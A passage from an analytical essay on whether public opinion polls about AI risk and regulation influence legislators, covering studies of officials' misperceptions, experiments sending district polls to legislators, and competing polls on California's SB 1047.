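Calling the politicians' guesses mistakes also assumes that the survey is a good standard. In 2016, Nevada voters approved a ballot measure to extend background checks to private gun sales with just over 50% of the vote, and Maine voters rejected a similar one, with about 48% in favour. Both results are much closer to the politicians' average guess than to the survey's 84%. Opponents had campaigned against both measures, and some people who like background checks may have disliked these particular versions. The politicians were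 still wrong about the question they were asked, which was how many residents would agree with a statement. But if a politician mainly wants to know how people would vote after a hard campaign, her low guess may have been the better forecast. Polls showing around 86% support for AI safety standards could similarly mislead her about how people would vote.

### Congressional staff

Members of Congress rely on senior aides to combine letters, lobbying and policy analysis into advice on how to vote. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked these aides in August 2016 to estimate their constituents' support for five policies. They received answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Aides to Democrats made up 54% of the sample, compared with 43% of all senior aides, but the sample otherwise closely resembled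 the whole group.

Among the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Their guesses ranged from 0% to 100%, although actual support for background checks, for example, was between 73% and 95% in every district and state. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated that support.

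Unlike the state politicians, aides within each party showed little sign of knowing how their own district differed from others. The researchers tested whether aides' guesses were related to actual opinion, separately for each party on each issue, and only two of the ten relationships were statistically significant. With around 50 aides in each party, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so this result is less certain than the finding about how large the aides' errors were.

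Aides whose own views differed from their constituents' guessed less accurately, as if they were projecting their views onto the district. So did aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups. These correlations don't establish causation, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues added two experiments.

One was a list experiment, which asks about something embarrassing without requiring anyone to admit to it. Half the respondents see a list of innocuous statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. On this estimate, about 45% of the aides had changed their opinion on legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. The figure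 is very rough because it comes from comparing two halves of a sample of only about 100. In the other experiment, aides saw correspondence about a policy and were more likely to think it represented their constituents if it came from businesses than from ordinary constituents.

House offices can't regularly run representative polls of their own, so aides count letters and calls, talk to community leaders and sometimes use polls from interest groups. A commissioned poll on AI would compete with these habits. More than 80% of the aides called constituents' opinions or messages extremely or very important to their advice, which suggests that many would want better information if they trusted it. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, reports that some offices already have access to district-level polling. It also finds that offices seek out stakeholders'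 views as well as receiving them, so an aide's choice of whom to call can shape what she thinks the public wants.

Projection extends beyond legislators' staff. The political scientist Alexander Furnas found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all assume the public agrees with them more than it does, a result he discussed on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. If the same is true of AI, officials who worry about extinction and officials who find the idea silly will both tend to think their voters agree with them.

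### A New Mexico experiment

The most encouraging evidence for pollsters comes from New Mexico. In the summer of 2008, the governor called the legislature into special session to vote on spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate from a budget surplus. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. New Mexico has 70 House districts, so the survey averaged about 150 people in each, with a margin of error of about ±8 points.

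Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than those who didn't. The recipients were chosen at random, so the difference is unlikely to be because some legislators generally listen more closely to voters. The finding suggests that legislators wanted to follow opinion in their districts but hadn't known what it was.

If legislators who got the results shared them with colleagues who hadn't, and this changed the colleagues' votes, the two groups would have voted more alike and the experiment would have understated the polling's effect. Alexander Coppock, another political scientist, reanalysed the data in 2014 and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large once he allowed for such sharing between legislators with similar ideologies. He withdrew that conclusion two years later in a correction, *Information Spillovers* (Coppock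 2016), because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally close ideologically. With the error fixed, there was too little evidence to conclude that second-hand information had changed anyone's vote. The correction doesn't affect the original finding about direct recipients, but it leaves campaigners without good evidence that results will spread through a legislature on their own.

### A dashboard few legislators opened

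Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried something similar with 2,346 state legislators. They built a website called District Pulse that showed estimates of local opinion on issues such as abortion, the minimum wage, gun background checks and the Affordable Care Act. To encourage trust in the site, they built it with help from a design firm that had political clients and asked current and former legislators to test it. They also explained in the invitations that the survey was large, publicly funded and unconnected to any party or interest group.

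In the first experiment, only 11% of the legislators opened it, after three rounds of emails and a round of phone calls. In the second, only 2.3% did. In the first experiment, 14% of Democrats opened it, compared with 8% of Republicans, although Republicans usually misjudge their districts more.

The legislators who did look at the figures seem to have learned nothing from them. In the first experiment, some saw figures for their own district on four of eight issues, while others saw only figures for their broad region of the United States, which would tell a state legislator little about her own voters. At least two weeks after the last invitation, an apparently unrelated researcher asked them to estimate opinion in their districts. Their estimates were wrong by an average of about 18 points on issues where they had seen district figures, about 16 where they had seen regional figures, and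 about 18 where they had seen none. These differences could easily be due to chance. Seeing district figures also made no detectable difference to what legislators thought of the policies or how they said they would vote.

This result is tentative because so few legislators answered the later survey. Eleven per cent of 2,346 is about 258 legislators, and only 22% of those, or about 57 people, responded. The researchers calculated that their design could reliably detect a 40% reduction in error, so they could have missed a smaller improvement. Their estimates are consistent with district data having reduced the error by up to a third. Still, nothing suggests an effect as large as the New Mexico experiment would predict, and the tiny share of legislators who opened the site is a problem whether or not the data helped those who did.

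### How both results can be right

The obvious difference is that Butler and Nickerson sent their results straight to legislators, whereas Kalla and Porter asked legislators to log in to a website. If reading a report makes legislators' estimates 10 points more accurate but only 11% of them read it, the average improvement across all legislators is about one point. But low readership can't be the whole explanation, because even the legislators who logged in didn't become noticeably more accurate.

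The New Mexico legislators also had a use for the information, because the survey covered proposals they were about to vote on. District Pulse covered eight national issues, and its readers wouldn't be voting on most of them that month. Busy people have little reason to remember percentages that don't affect their work.

The issues also differed. Few legislators probably had a firm idea of what their voters thought about a one-time rebate, since hardly anyone had discussed it before. On abortion or the Affordable Care Act, they could base their guesses on years of letters, party arguments and election results. They may have had good reason to give one more survey little weight, or they may have ignored it without good reason.

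The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Butler and Nickerson looked at votes soon after legislators received the survey results, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to estimate public opinion weeks later. A legislator could use a figure to decide how to vote and forget it within a month. Chance may also explain part of the difference in findings, since Butler and Nickerson studied a single session in one state, and Kalla and Porter got follow-up answers from only a few dozen of the legislators who had opened the site.

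Most polls on AI risk have more in common with District Pulse than with the New Mexico survey. A national poll of 1,000 adults includes only about two people from each of the 435 congressional districts. The kind of modelling that Rethink Priorities used to correct its sample can also estimate opinion by district from a national survey, but researchers use surveys with tens of thousands of respondents for this. Many AI polls also ask about broad principles rather than a particular bill, and their sponsors publish the results whether or not a vote is coming. A group copying the New Mexico design would pick one state with a vote due on an AI bill, ask about that bill, survey enough people in each district, and send the results directly to each legislator. This would cost more than a national poll and produce fewer headlines, but on present evidence it seems more likely to change votes.

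Even an official who accepts the corrected figure may not act on it. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by state legislators with the results of referendums on the same laws in their districts. The legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and their votes depended more on their own ideology than on constituents' opinion. Some of the mismatches may come from ignorance of what voters want, but another poll wouldn't change the vote of a legislator who disagrees with her voters on principle.

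### What officials think about AI

Officials may not yet have firm views on AI, and in that respect it might be more like the New Mexico tax rebate than like abortion. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so comparing them gives some idea of how such officials reacted to it.

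| Local officials' answers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These shifts are too large to be chance if the samples were comparable. They came at about the same time as the jump in public concern that Pew recorded. The questions differ, but officials and the public seem to have reacted to the same news in the same direction. Many officials would probably have become more cautious about AI without seeing any polls, which makes it harder to credit polls with the change.

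Local officials, like the public, differed by party more over AI policy than over AI's dangers. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about AI's likely harms and benefits, but Democrats were more willing to support particular rules. In the two surveys combined, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. In their own community, 48% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected more jobs. Most (72%) favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, either before they are widely used or while they are in use, which is a much broader aim than preventing extinction.

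About half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. People this unsure about AI may also be unsure what their voters think of it, in which case a good survey could influence them more than a survey on abortion would. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so most lacked the pressing reason to pay attention that the New Mexico legislators had. These officials also run towns and counties, and the later survey is more than three years old, so members of Congress in 2026 may feel differently.

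The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how to get the attention of officials with more power over AI. Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and tracked their responses. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information. Both kinds drew more engagement than a plainer message, and the stories did about as well as the expert information. The experiment measured attention to policy, not changes in position, and it didn't test polling. But it suggests that a survey sponsor might get more legislators to read its results by adding an account of someone AI has harmed.

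Hatz and colleagues asked officials for their own views, not what they thought the public believed. If officials project their views onto the public, as the congressional aides seemed to, then many of the 74% who wanted regulation in 2023 probably thought their voters wanted it too. Those officials would learn little from a poll showing broad public support for regulation. They might learn more from a poll on a narrower question, such as whether voters would accept slower development in exchange for independent testing, or how many would choose a candidate based on the issue. Researchers could find out where officials are wrong by asking them to guess how their constituents would respond to the CAIS statement and several specific policy questions, then asking those constituents the same questions.

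### How far a poll should move an official

How much an official changes her mind depends on how sure she was beforehand and how far she trusts the poll. Both can be expressed as numbers of respondents. Suppose she thinks 50% of her voters support an AI bill, and she is about as confident in this as she would be in a survey of 200 people that she had run herself. She then sees a poll of 1,000 people showing 72% support. A reasonable new estimate is the average of the two figures, weighted by the number of respondents behind each:

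new estimate = (200 × 50% + 1,000 × 72%) / (200 + 1,000) ≈ 68%

This is the standard Bayesian rule for combining an earlier estimate of a percentage with new survey data, and it assumes that she trusts the poll completely. Now suppose a campaign group paid for it, and she suspects that the sample was poor, so she gives it only as much weight as 100 good respondents:

new estimate = (200 × 50% + 100 × 72%) / (200 + 100) ≈ 57%

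She has seen the same result in both cases, but distrust reduces the change in her estimate from 18 points to 7.

| The official's attitude | Weight of her guess | Weight of the poll | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly unsure, trusts the poll | 200 | 1,000 | 68% |
| Fairly unsure, distrusts the poll | 200 | 100 | 57% |
| Very sure, trusts the poll | 2,000 | 1,000 | 57% |
| Almost no idea, trusts the poll | 20 | 1,000 | 72% |

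A poll has little effect on an official who is very sure of her guess, just as it has little effect on one who distrusts the poll. The remedy depends on which reason is responsible, and the small effect alone doesn't reveal that. A more respected pollster would help with the official who distrusts the poll, but would do much less for the one who already thinks she knows her voters. The last row may describe the New Mexico legislators, who probably had little idea what their voters thought of the rebate. The legislators who looked at District Pulse may have been closer to the third row.

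The calculation assumes that officials who distrust a poll think it is imprecise, but they often worry instead that the sponsor has slanted it. Suppose the official thinks loaded wording added 15 points to the result. She reads the 72% as 57%, gives the poll the full weight of its 1,000 respondents, and arrives at an estimate of about 56%. If the sponsor paid for ten times as many respondents, her estimate would rise by only about one point, because a larger sample doesn't correct slanted wording. The sponsor would do better to publish the full questionnaire, test a less favourable wording, or let a pollster with no stake in the result choose the questions.

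A less striking poll can therefore be more persuasive. If the official sees only an independent poll of 1,000 people showing 65% support, and trusts it fully, her estimate rises from 50% to about 62%. If she will vote for an AI bill only if she thinks at least 60% of her voters support it, that poll is enough to win her vote, while the campaign group's poll showing 72% support is not.

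## How survey results reach officials and the press

The official in that calculation had already seen the poll, but most sponsors never get their poll to an official. Her office receives more documents than anyone there can read, so she is more likely to learn of a result from a news story, a lobbyist, a witness at a hearing, a government report or her own campaign consultant. Someone has to choose a few results for her from a long questionnaire, and usually rewords them.

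A poll can reach officials without influencing them. If a senator quotes a poll in a speech, she or her speechwriter has seen it, but she might have given much the same speech anyway. Showing that the poll changed something requires comparing what she did with what she was doing before, or with what similar senators who never saw it did. Plenty of evidence shows that journalists, campaigners and a few executives have seen AI polls, but very little shows that the polls changed anyone's decision.

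### An exclusive for Axios

The AI Policy Institute announced itself with a July 2023 YouGov poll, in which 70% of voters agreed with the CAIS statement, and gave the results to the news site Axios before anyone else. Such an exclusive gives the journalist a story that no competitor has, and probably gets the sponsor more prominent coverage than a press release would. Axios' *Exclusive poll* led with the finding that majorities in both parties worried about AI and supported federal regulation, and noted that such agreement is rare. It also added a caveat that the institute hadn't supplied. In a study by the accounting firm KPMG, only 49% of Americans were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

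In its launch release, the AI Policy Institute wrote of channelling public feeling to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and of using polls to build relationships with lawmakers and become known as an expert on AI safety. A poll could therefore be worth the money if it got the institute a meeting with a legislator, whatever the legislator thought of the results. The institute also conceded that AI was less salient than other political topics. This was an understatement, since AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) put the share of Americans who considered AI the most important issue below 1%.

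Other outlets repeated the figures, and on 11 August the institute released more findings from the same July survey, about policies such as labelling AI-generated images, which gave journalists a second occasion to write about it. The results also reached Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* quotes him as saying that they appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion".

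In September the institute gave Vox an exclusive on a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters, 63% of whom said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans. Vox reported that Americans largely don't want superintelligence, then concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unpopular in America, treating the two as the same thing. Many researchers use AGI to mean a system that roughly matches people at most tasks, so a voter could welcome AGI and still want the law to stop far more capable systems.

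Vox's article also mentions that Clark had recently asked in his newsletter how much permission AI developers need from society before changing it. This doesn't show that the July poll, which Clark had commented on, prompted the question. The passage Vox quotes is about social media and Uber, not surveys, and people in AI companies had many other reasons to ask the question in 2023.

### What the headlines left out

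AI Impacts lists the answers to the July questions, so readers can compare what was written about the poll with what voters told YouGov.

| Published claim | Answers to YouGov's questions |
|---|---|
| 86% believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | 28% called this extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely |
| 76% believe AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 24% were extremely concerned about this, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned |
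| 72% prefer slowing AI development, 8% speeding it up | 72% to 12% on one question, 82% to 8% on another |
| Americans reject industry self-regulation by 6 to 1 | 82% to 13% agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves |

Without the "somewhat" answers, the 86% falls to 53% and the 76% to 43%. Including them is defensible, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is somewhat likely believes it could happen. But the 76% told YouGov how concerned they were, not what they believed.

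The third claim seems to combine the support from one question with the opposition from another. For the question that produced the 82% figure, voters first read brief arguments, then chose between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported the 82% figure and Axios reported the 72% figure, so their readers saw different results from the same survey.

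The 6-to-1 claim comes from a memo that the campaign group Public Citizen wrote almost three years later. The arithmetic is right, but YouGov had also asked voters directly whether they preferred government regulation or industry self-regulation. They chose government regulation by 57% to 18%, about 3 to 1. Some people evidently distrust tech executives but aren't sure they want government regulation.

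Old figures can also mislead readers when they appear without dates. The launch release put the share of voters who thought a catastrophe was possible at 83% in its opening and 86% in its list of findings. In November 2026 the AI Policy Institute's home page still showed the 83% figure with no date, next to a finding that 54% expected human-level AI within five years. Voters who gave that answer in July 2023 meant by mid-2028, but a congressional aide reading the page in 2026 would naturally have taken it to mean by 2031.

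The choice of which results to publicize matters as much as how the questions are worded. The AI Policy Institute's own account of the September survey, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, leads with the 73% who wanted AI companies held liable and omits the 63% figure that Vox publicized. In it, Daniel Colson, the institute's director, described voters as unconcerned about the United States falling behind China. This fits the 67% who told YouGov they would restrict how powerful AI models can become even if the country risked falling behind. But 73% also wanted to limit Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, so voters did care what China could do with AI.

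### What news coverage can do

The usual reason for courting journalists is agenda-setting, the theory that news coverage affects which issues people consider important, even when it doesn't affect which side they take. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested it during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the results in 1972. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and measured how much coverage each issue got in the news those voters followed. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

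McCombs and Shaw's result is weaker than it looks because they compared only five broad issues, and editors may have been covering what voters already cared about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed the second weakness in experiments in the 1980s. They edited television news so that some people saw extra stories about one problem over several days, and those viewers came to rate that problem as more important.

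The theory is only mildly encouraging for sponsors of AI polls. The effect depends on repeated coverage, and the press usually covers a poll for a day. A sponsor who publishes surveys for years has a better chance of producing the effect, but it is still an effect on how much attention people pay to the issue. A reader who learns that 86% of voters think AI could cause a catastrophe may think about AI more often without wanting any particular law.

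Officials also follow the news. In a study published in 1983, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues interviewed members of the public and policymakers before and after NBC broadcast a report on fraud in home health care. After the broadcast, the policymakers considered the problem more important and thought the public cared more about it. But policy changed because journalists and Senate staff had worked together before the broadcast, not because viewers demanded it. If AI is similar, a survey's sponsor may gain more from reaching one reporter who already talks to committee staff than from reaching several who don't.

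### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the same poll might matter in one month and not in another. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport, and described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and what officials take to be the national mood. New policy becomes likely when the three meet, for example when an accident happens while a finished bill is waiting and a majority that favors it has just taken office. These openings close quickly, so people may spend years getting a proposal ready.

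On this account, a poll matters mainly through its effect on politics. It can persuade officials that the national mood favours a proposal, or at least that they can safely back it. It can't replace an accident that draws attention to a problem, or a drafted bill. Officials also have other ways to gauge the mood. The politicians Kingdon studied relied largely on letters, meetings and newspapers.

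In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a survey of Americans and an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The survey supported the case for a ban by suggesting that the public had not bought in. It found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Fewer than one in ten wanted AI at the level of human experts to be developed through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

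After a joint release, nobody can tell which part an official noticed. Nobel laureates, a former White House strategist and a British prince had signed the letter, and any of those names might have led a legislator to read about it. Kingdon would also have predicted that little would happen soon. The letter's backers had a proposal and a favourable mood, but no disaster had made officials feel they had to act. A year later, Congress had passed nothing of the kind.

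### Memos and meetings

Campaigners can choose who a memo is for and leave out whatever doesn't help their case. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) is in effect addressed to lawmakers. Public Citizen warns in the subtitle that any lawmaker aligned with the industry "is on the wrong side of public opinion". The memo has 24 entries, five of them on polls by the AI Policy Institute. Public Citizen claims that the findings hold across a decade of polls, but the oldest poll in the memo is from December 2021.

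An aide who read only the opening of Public Citizen's memo would see the claim that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but the survey results listed below it support a milder claim. Public Citizen writes that 57% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey reject the development of expert-level AI under current conditions. That figure combines the 17% of adults who would never allow it with the 40% who would allow it once someone had shown that it was safe and controllable. The memo also includes the finding from a December 2025 Fox News poll that only 1 in 10 voters wanted the president to regulate AI, but omits that more voters picked the technology industry as overseer than picked Congress.

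Two months later, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) undercut the claim about opposition to development. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. A campaigner could therefore accurately tell a legislator that either 63% or 21% of voters prefer a ban, depending on the alternative.

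Other sponsors aim their polls at particular legislators. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) describes how a campaign group polled Representative Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district in June 2026 to show that her constituents opposed her position on AI laws. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes a broader attempt, which surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states, most with competitive Senate races. In the House districts, 81% preferred guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. Each district had about 283 respondents on average, which would give a margin of error of nearly ±6 points even if the sample were random. Results that precise would be useful to a legislator, but the headline figure pools all ten districts, so a member from Iowa can't tell from it what Iowans think.

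ControlAI, a London campaign group, combined a poll with personal meetings. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the group. Of these, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI gave the results to Time magazine and published a statement from 16 British lawmakers who wanted binding rules. Its staff kept briefing members of both houses of Parliament, and by December more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its call for regulation.

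Those signatures are better evidence than any news story, because each parliamentarian had to act publicly. But ControlAI's staff had also briefed many of them in person about the danger, and later signatories could see that colleagues had already signed. It is therefore unclear how much the poll mattered, if at all. ControlAI could find out by mentioning the poll in a random half of its briefings and comparing how many parliamentarians sign in each half.

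Even a pollster with unusual access may achieve little. In December 2025 Tony Fabrizio, President Trump's pollster, and his colleague Bob Ward wrote a memo advising Trump and the Republicans to regulate AI federally. According to Daily Kos' *Trump's personal pollster may find himself on the boss' naughty list* (2025), they argued that protecting children from AI could turn a defeat in the midterms into a victory. Their evidence was an informed ballot question, in which the pollster describes what the candidates stand for and then asks how people would vote. Daily Kos, a Democratic-leaning site, objected that such questions are useful for testing messages but don't predict elections. The objection is fair because most voters never hear the message read out to them, and certainly not without a reply from the other side.

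Ten months later, the Trump administration had largely backed away from federal regulation, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Trump may have rejected the advice or never read it, even though the sponsor probably had as strong a claim to his attention as any.

### Hearings, reports and official surveys

A poll cited in a hearing becomes part of the official record, where researchers can find it, so campaigners like to release polls during hearings. On 16 May 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee, The Tech Oversight Project's *My worst fear is that we cause significant harm to the world* (2023) publicised a survey in which voters trusted Congress over tech companies by 2 to 1 to set safeguards. The release presents the survey alongside Altman's testimony, but it isn't evidence that a senator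 used the survey.

The AI Policy Institute's 2023 figures can be traced through newspapers and campaign documents, but there is no well-documented case of a member of Congress citing them in a hearing, a bill or an official report. This is only weak evidence that nobody used them, because aides write private briefings and legislators often refer to "the polls" without saying which. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that used the institute's later polling to argue for regulation, conceded that Congress had not yet acted on voters' preferences. It cited marijuana legalisation as an encouraging precedent, since polls showed majority support years before politicians passed legislation. The comparison leaves out ideas that have stayed popular without becoming law, such as term limits for members of Congress, which are on the group's own list.

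Survey results enter the official record much more easily when officials ask for them. The political scientist Michael Neblo and his colleagues surveyed 1,001 American adults for a House subcommittee on modernising Congress, and Neblo then presented the results in testimony, according to Ohio State University. The survey covered how people want to communicate with their representatives, including AI as a possible tool for congressional offices, but not AI risk. Because the subcommittee wanted the results and knew who had produced them, Neblo didn't have to overcome the inattention and distrust that other sponsors face.

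Governments also commission their own surveys on AI. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker in 2021. The survey covers several thousand adults online and about 200 people with little internet access by telephone. At least a few civil servants are bound to read the results, because they manage the survey and write it up.

The civil servants also choose the questions, and the tracker is mostly about trust, data sharing and everyday uses of AI. A department is unlikely to learn that the public wants something it never thought to ask about. Official surveys may also follow decisions instead of guiding them. The British government asked people in several countries about the CAIS statement around the time of the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It had announced the summit in June, so the survey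 can't have been a reason for holding it, though the results may have helped ministers defend it.

### Candidates in 2026

Candidates have the most obvious reason to care about polls, and many changed what they said about AI during the 2026 campaign. Nearly all of these changes were about data centres. According to a Washington Post analysis cited by PBS, candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and data centres made up by far the largest share of the policies they discussed.

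Public opinion turned against data centres quickly. Brookings (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which Americans were evenly split, with 44% in support, and describes a shift to opposition before the midterms. Axios (2026) reported in February that likely Democratic presidential candidates who had courted data centres with tax breaks, including the governors of Illinois, Pennsylvania and Maryland, were backing away from them amid a voter backlash.

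Republicans followed in August, when the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, sent AI companies a private memo warning that data centres were hurting Senator Jon Husted in Ohio. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) made the memo public on 19 August. The committee wrote that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interpreted the memo as a plea for the industry to pay for advertising, which would give the committee a motive to make the danger sound severe.

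Northeastern University reports that, around the same time, the Michigan Senate candidate Mike Rogers called for a one-year statewide moratorium, and Representative Tom Barrett attacked "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to protect local control. The timing doesn't show that the memo caused this, because the committee had written to companies, not candidates, and Texas governor Greg Abbott, who joined in, was publicising a directive he had issued earlier. The Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that Republican officials were urging candidates to adapt their positions to local worries about electricity and water.

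Polling probably contributed to these shifts, since campaigns in close races poll constantly, but its influence is hard to separate from that of everything else those campaigns knew. Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, was spending millions of dollars on advertisements calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio", and residents were visibly protesting at planning meetings. Interest groups were also advising Democrats. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes a memo from Climate Power, a group that wanted data centres to run on clean energy and tech companies to pay their own way.

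Three years of campaigners' polls on safety rules and loss of control seem to have had less effect on candidates. Support for regulation was already lopsided in 2023, so it can't explain why politicians changed their message only in 2026. Lobbying money also gave candidates a reason to stay quiet. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that party strategists advised Democrats not to antagonise a pro-AI group with more than $300 million to spend, even though polls favoured regulation. A candidate who promised AI rules might win few votes by it and would certainly face opposing advertisements. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, said it would often be "easier to say nothing" than to risk $20 million of spending against you.

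Polls may have influenced donors more than candidates. Anthropic has ties to Public First, a political spending network (unrelated to the British consultancy of the same name) that backs candidates who want AI guardrails. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (2026) quotes a statement that cites polls showing "overwhelming voter support for guardrails" to justify such efforts. This kind of spending can give candidates who would otherwise keep quiet a reason to speak up.

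Late in the campaign, journalists were still treating opinions about AI as evidence of how people would vote. The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58% opposed companies building it. Mousicos reported this a few days before the election under a headline suggesting that superintelligence could affect how people voted. Opposition to a technology in a survey is not evidence that it will affect votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal ran a post-election poll in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

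Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the Democrats had by then won control of Congress and Brown had beaten Husted. Voters had also sided against data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Some members of Congress took the results as a mandate. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) quote Representative Greg Casar calling the protection of Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority for the new majority, and Senator Ed Markey promising tech executives a great many subpoenas.

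Casar and Markey were responding to an election rather than a survey, and Buchanan's 1% gives some reason to doubt their reading of it. Even if they misread the election, that may not change much about what they do. Markey was already writing laws to restrain internet companies in the 1990s, so neither the polls nor the election had to convince him. The election did give his party control of the committees that can issue subpoenas.

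## When rival polls are used to fight over a bill

In August 2024 two pollsters asked Californians about the same AI safety bill, roughly a week apart. One found 65% support and the other 28%. Each surveyed about 1,000 people online, so chance can't explain a gap that size. The poll that found 65% came from a group that wanted a strong version of the bill to pass, and a group that wanted the bill to fail paid for the other.

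The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) produced the 65% figure. In *Poll*, the release announcing it, AIPI says its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. A sponsor can mislead people by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, even if its sample is sound and its percentages are accurate.

In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from a month earlier, support varied with the question. Of the 1,000 Californians surveyed, 74% supported the bill's requirement for safety measures and 59% supported the bill itself. But only 47% thought their state legislators should vote for it, and 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a legislator who had supported it. AIPI published all four figures, and a campaigner could accurately use any of them as a headline.

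### Four descriptions of one bill

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model, or more than $10 million adapting one. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that didn't.

The earliest of the polls had the best sample. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) drew 800 likely voters from the official voter file in May and interviewed them by phone and online, in English and Spanish. The pollsters described a proposal to make companies test for dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on the power grid, but gave no argument against it, and 77% of respondents supported it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill,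 commissioned the poll.

AIPI's July survey presented both sides. Voters read that the bill would make developers liable for a catastrophe if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which is hard to object to. They also read a real counterargument, that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape and push companies out of California. But AIPI also had opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable.

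The 28% comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by a partner at the polling firm Bold Decision. Respondents read that the bill would create an agency to determine how AI models can be developed, that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that companies might leave the state. The description did not mention safety tests or catastrophes. In the previous question, respondents had read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had roughly 18 million jobs at the time.

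Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the sponsor was the California Chamber of Commerce. A spokeswoman told him that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. That may be true of the fines, but few small startups spend $100 million on training a model.

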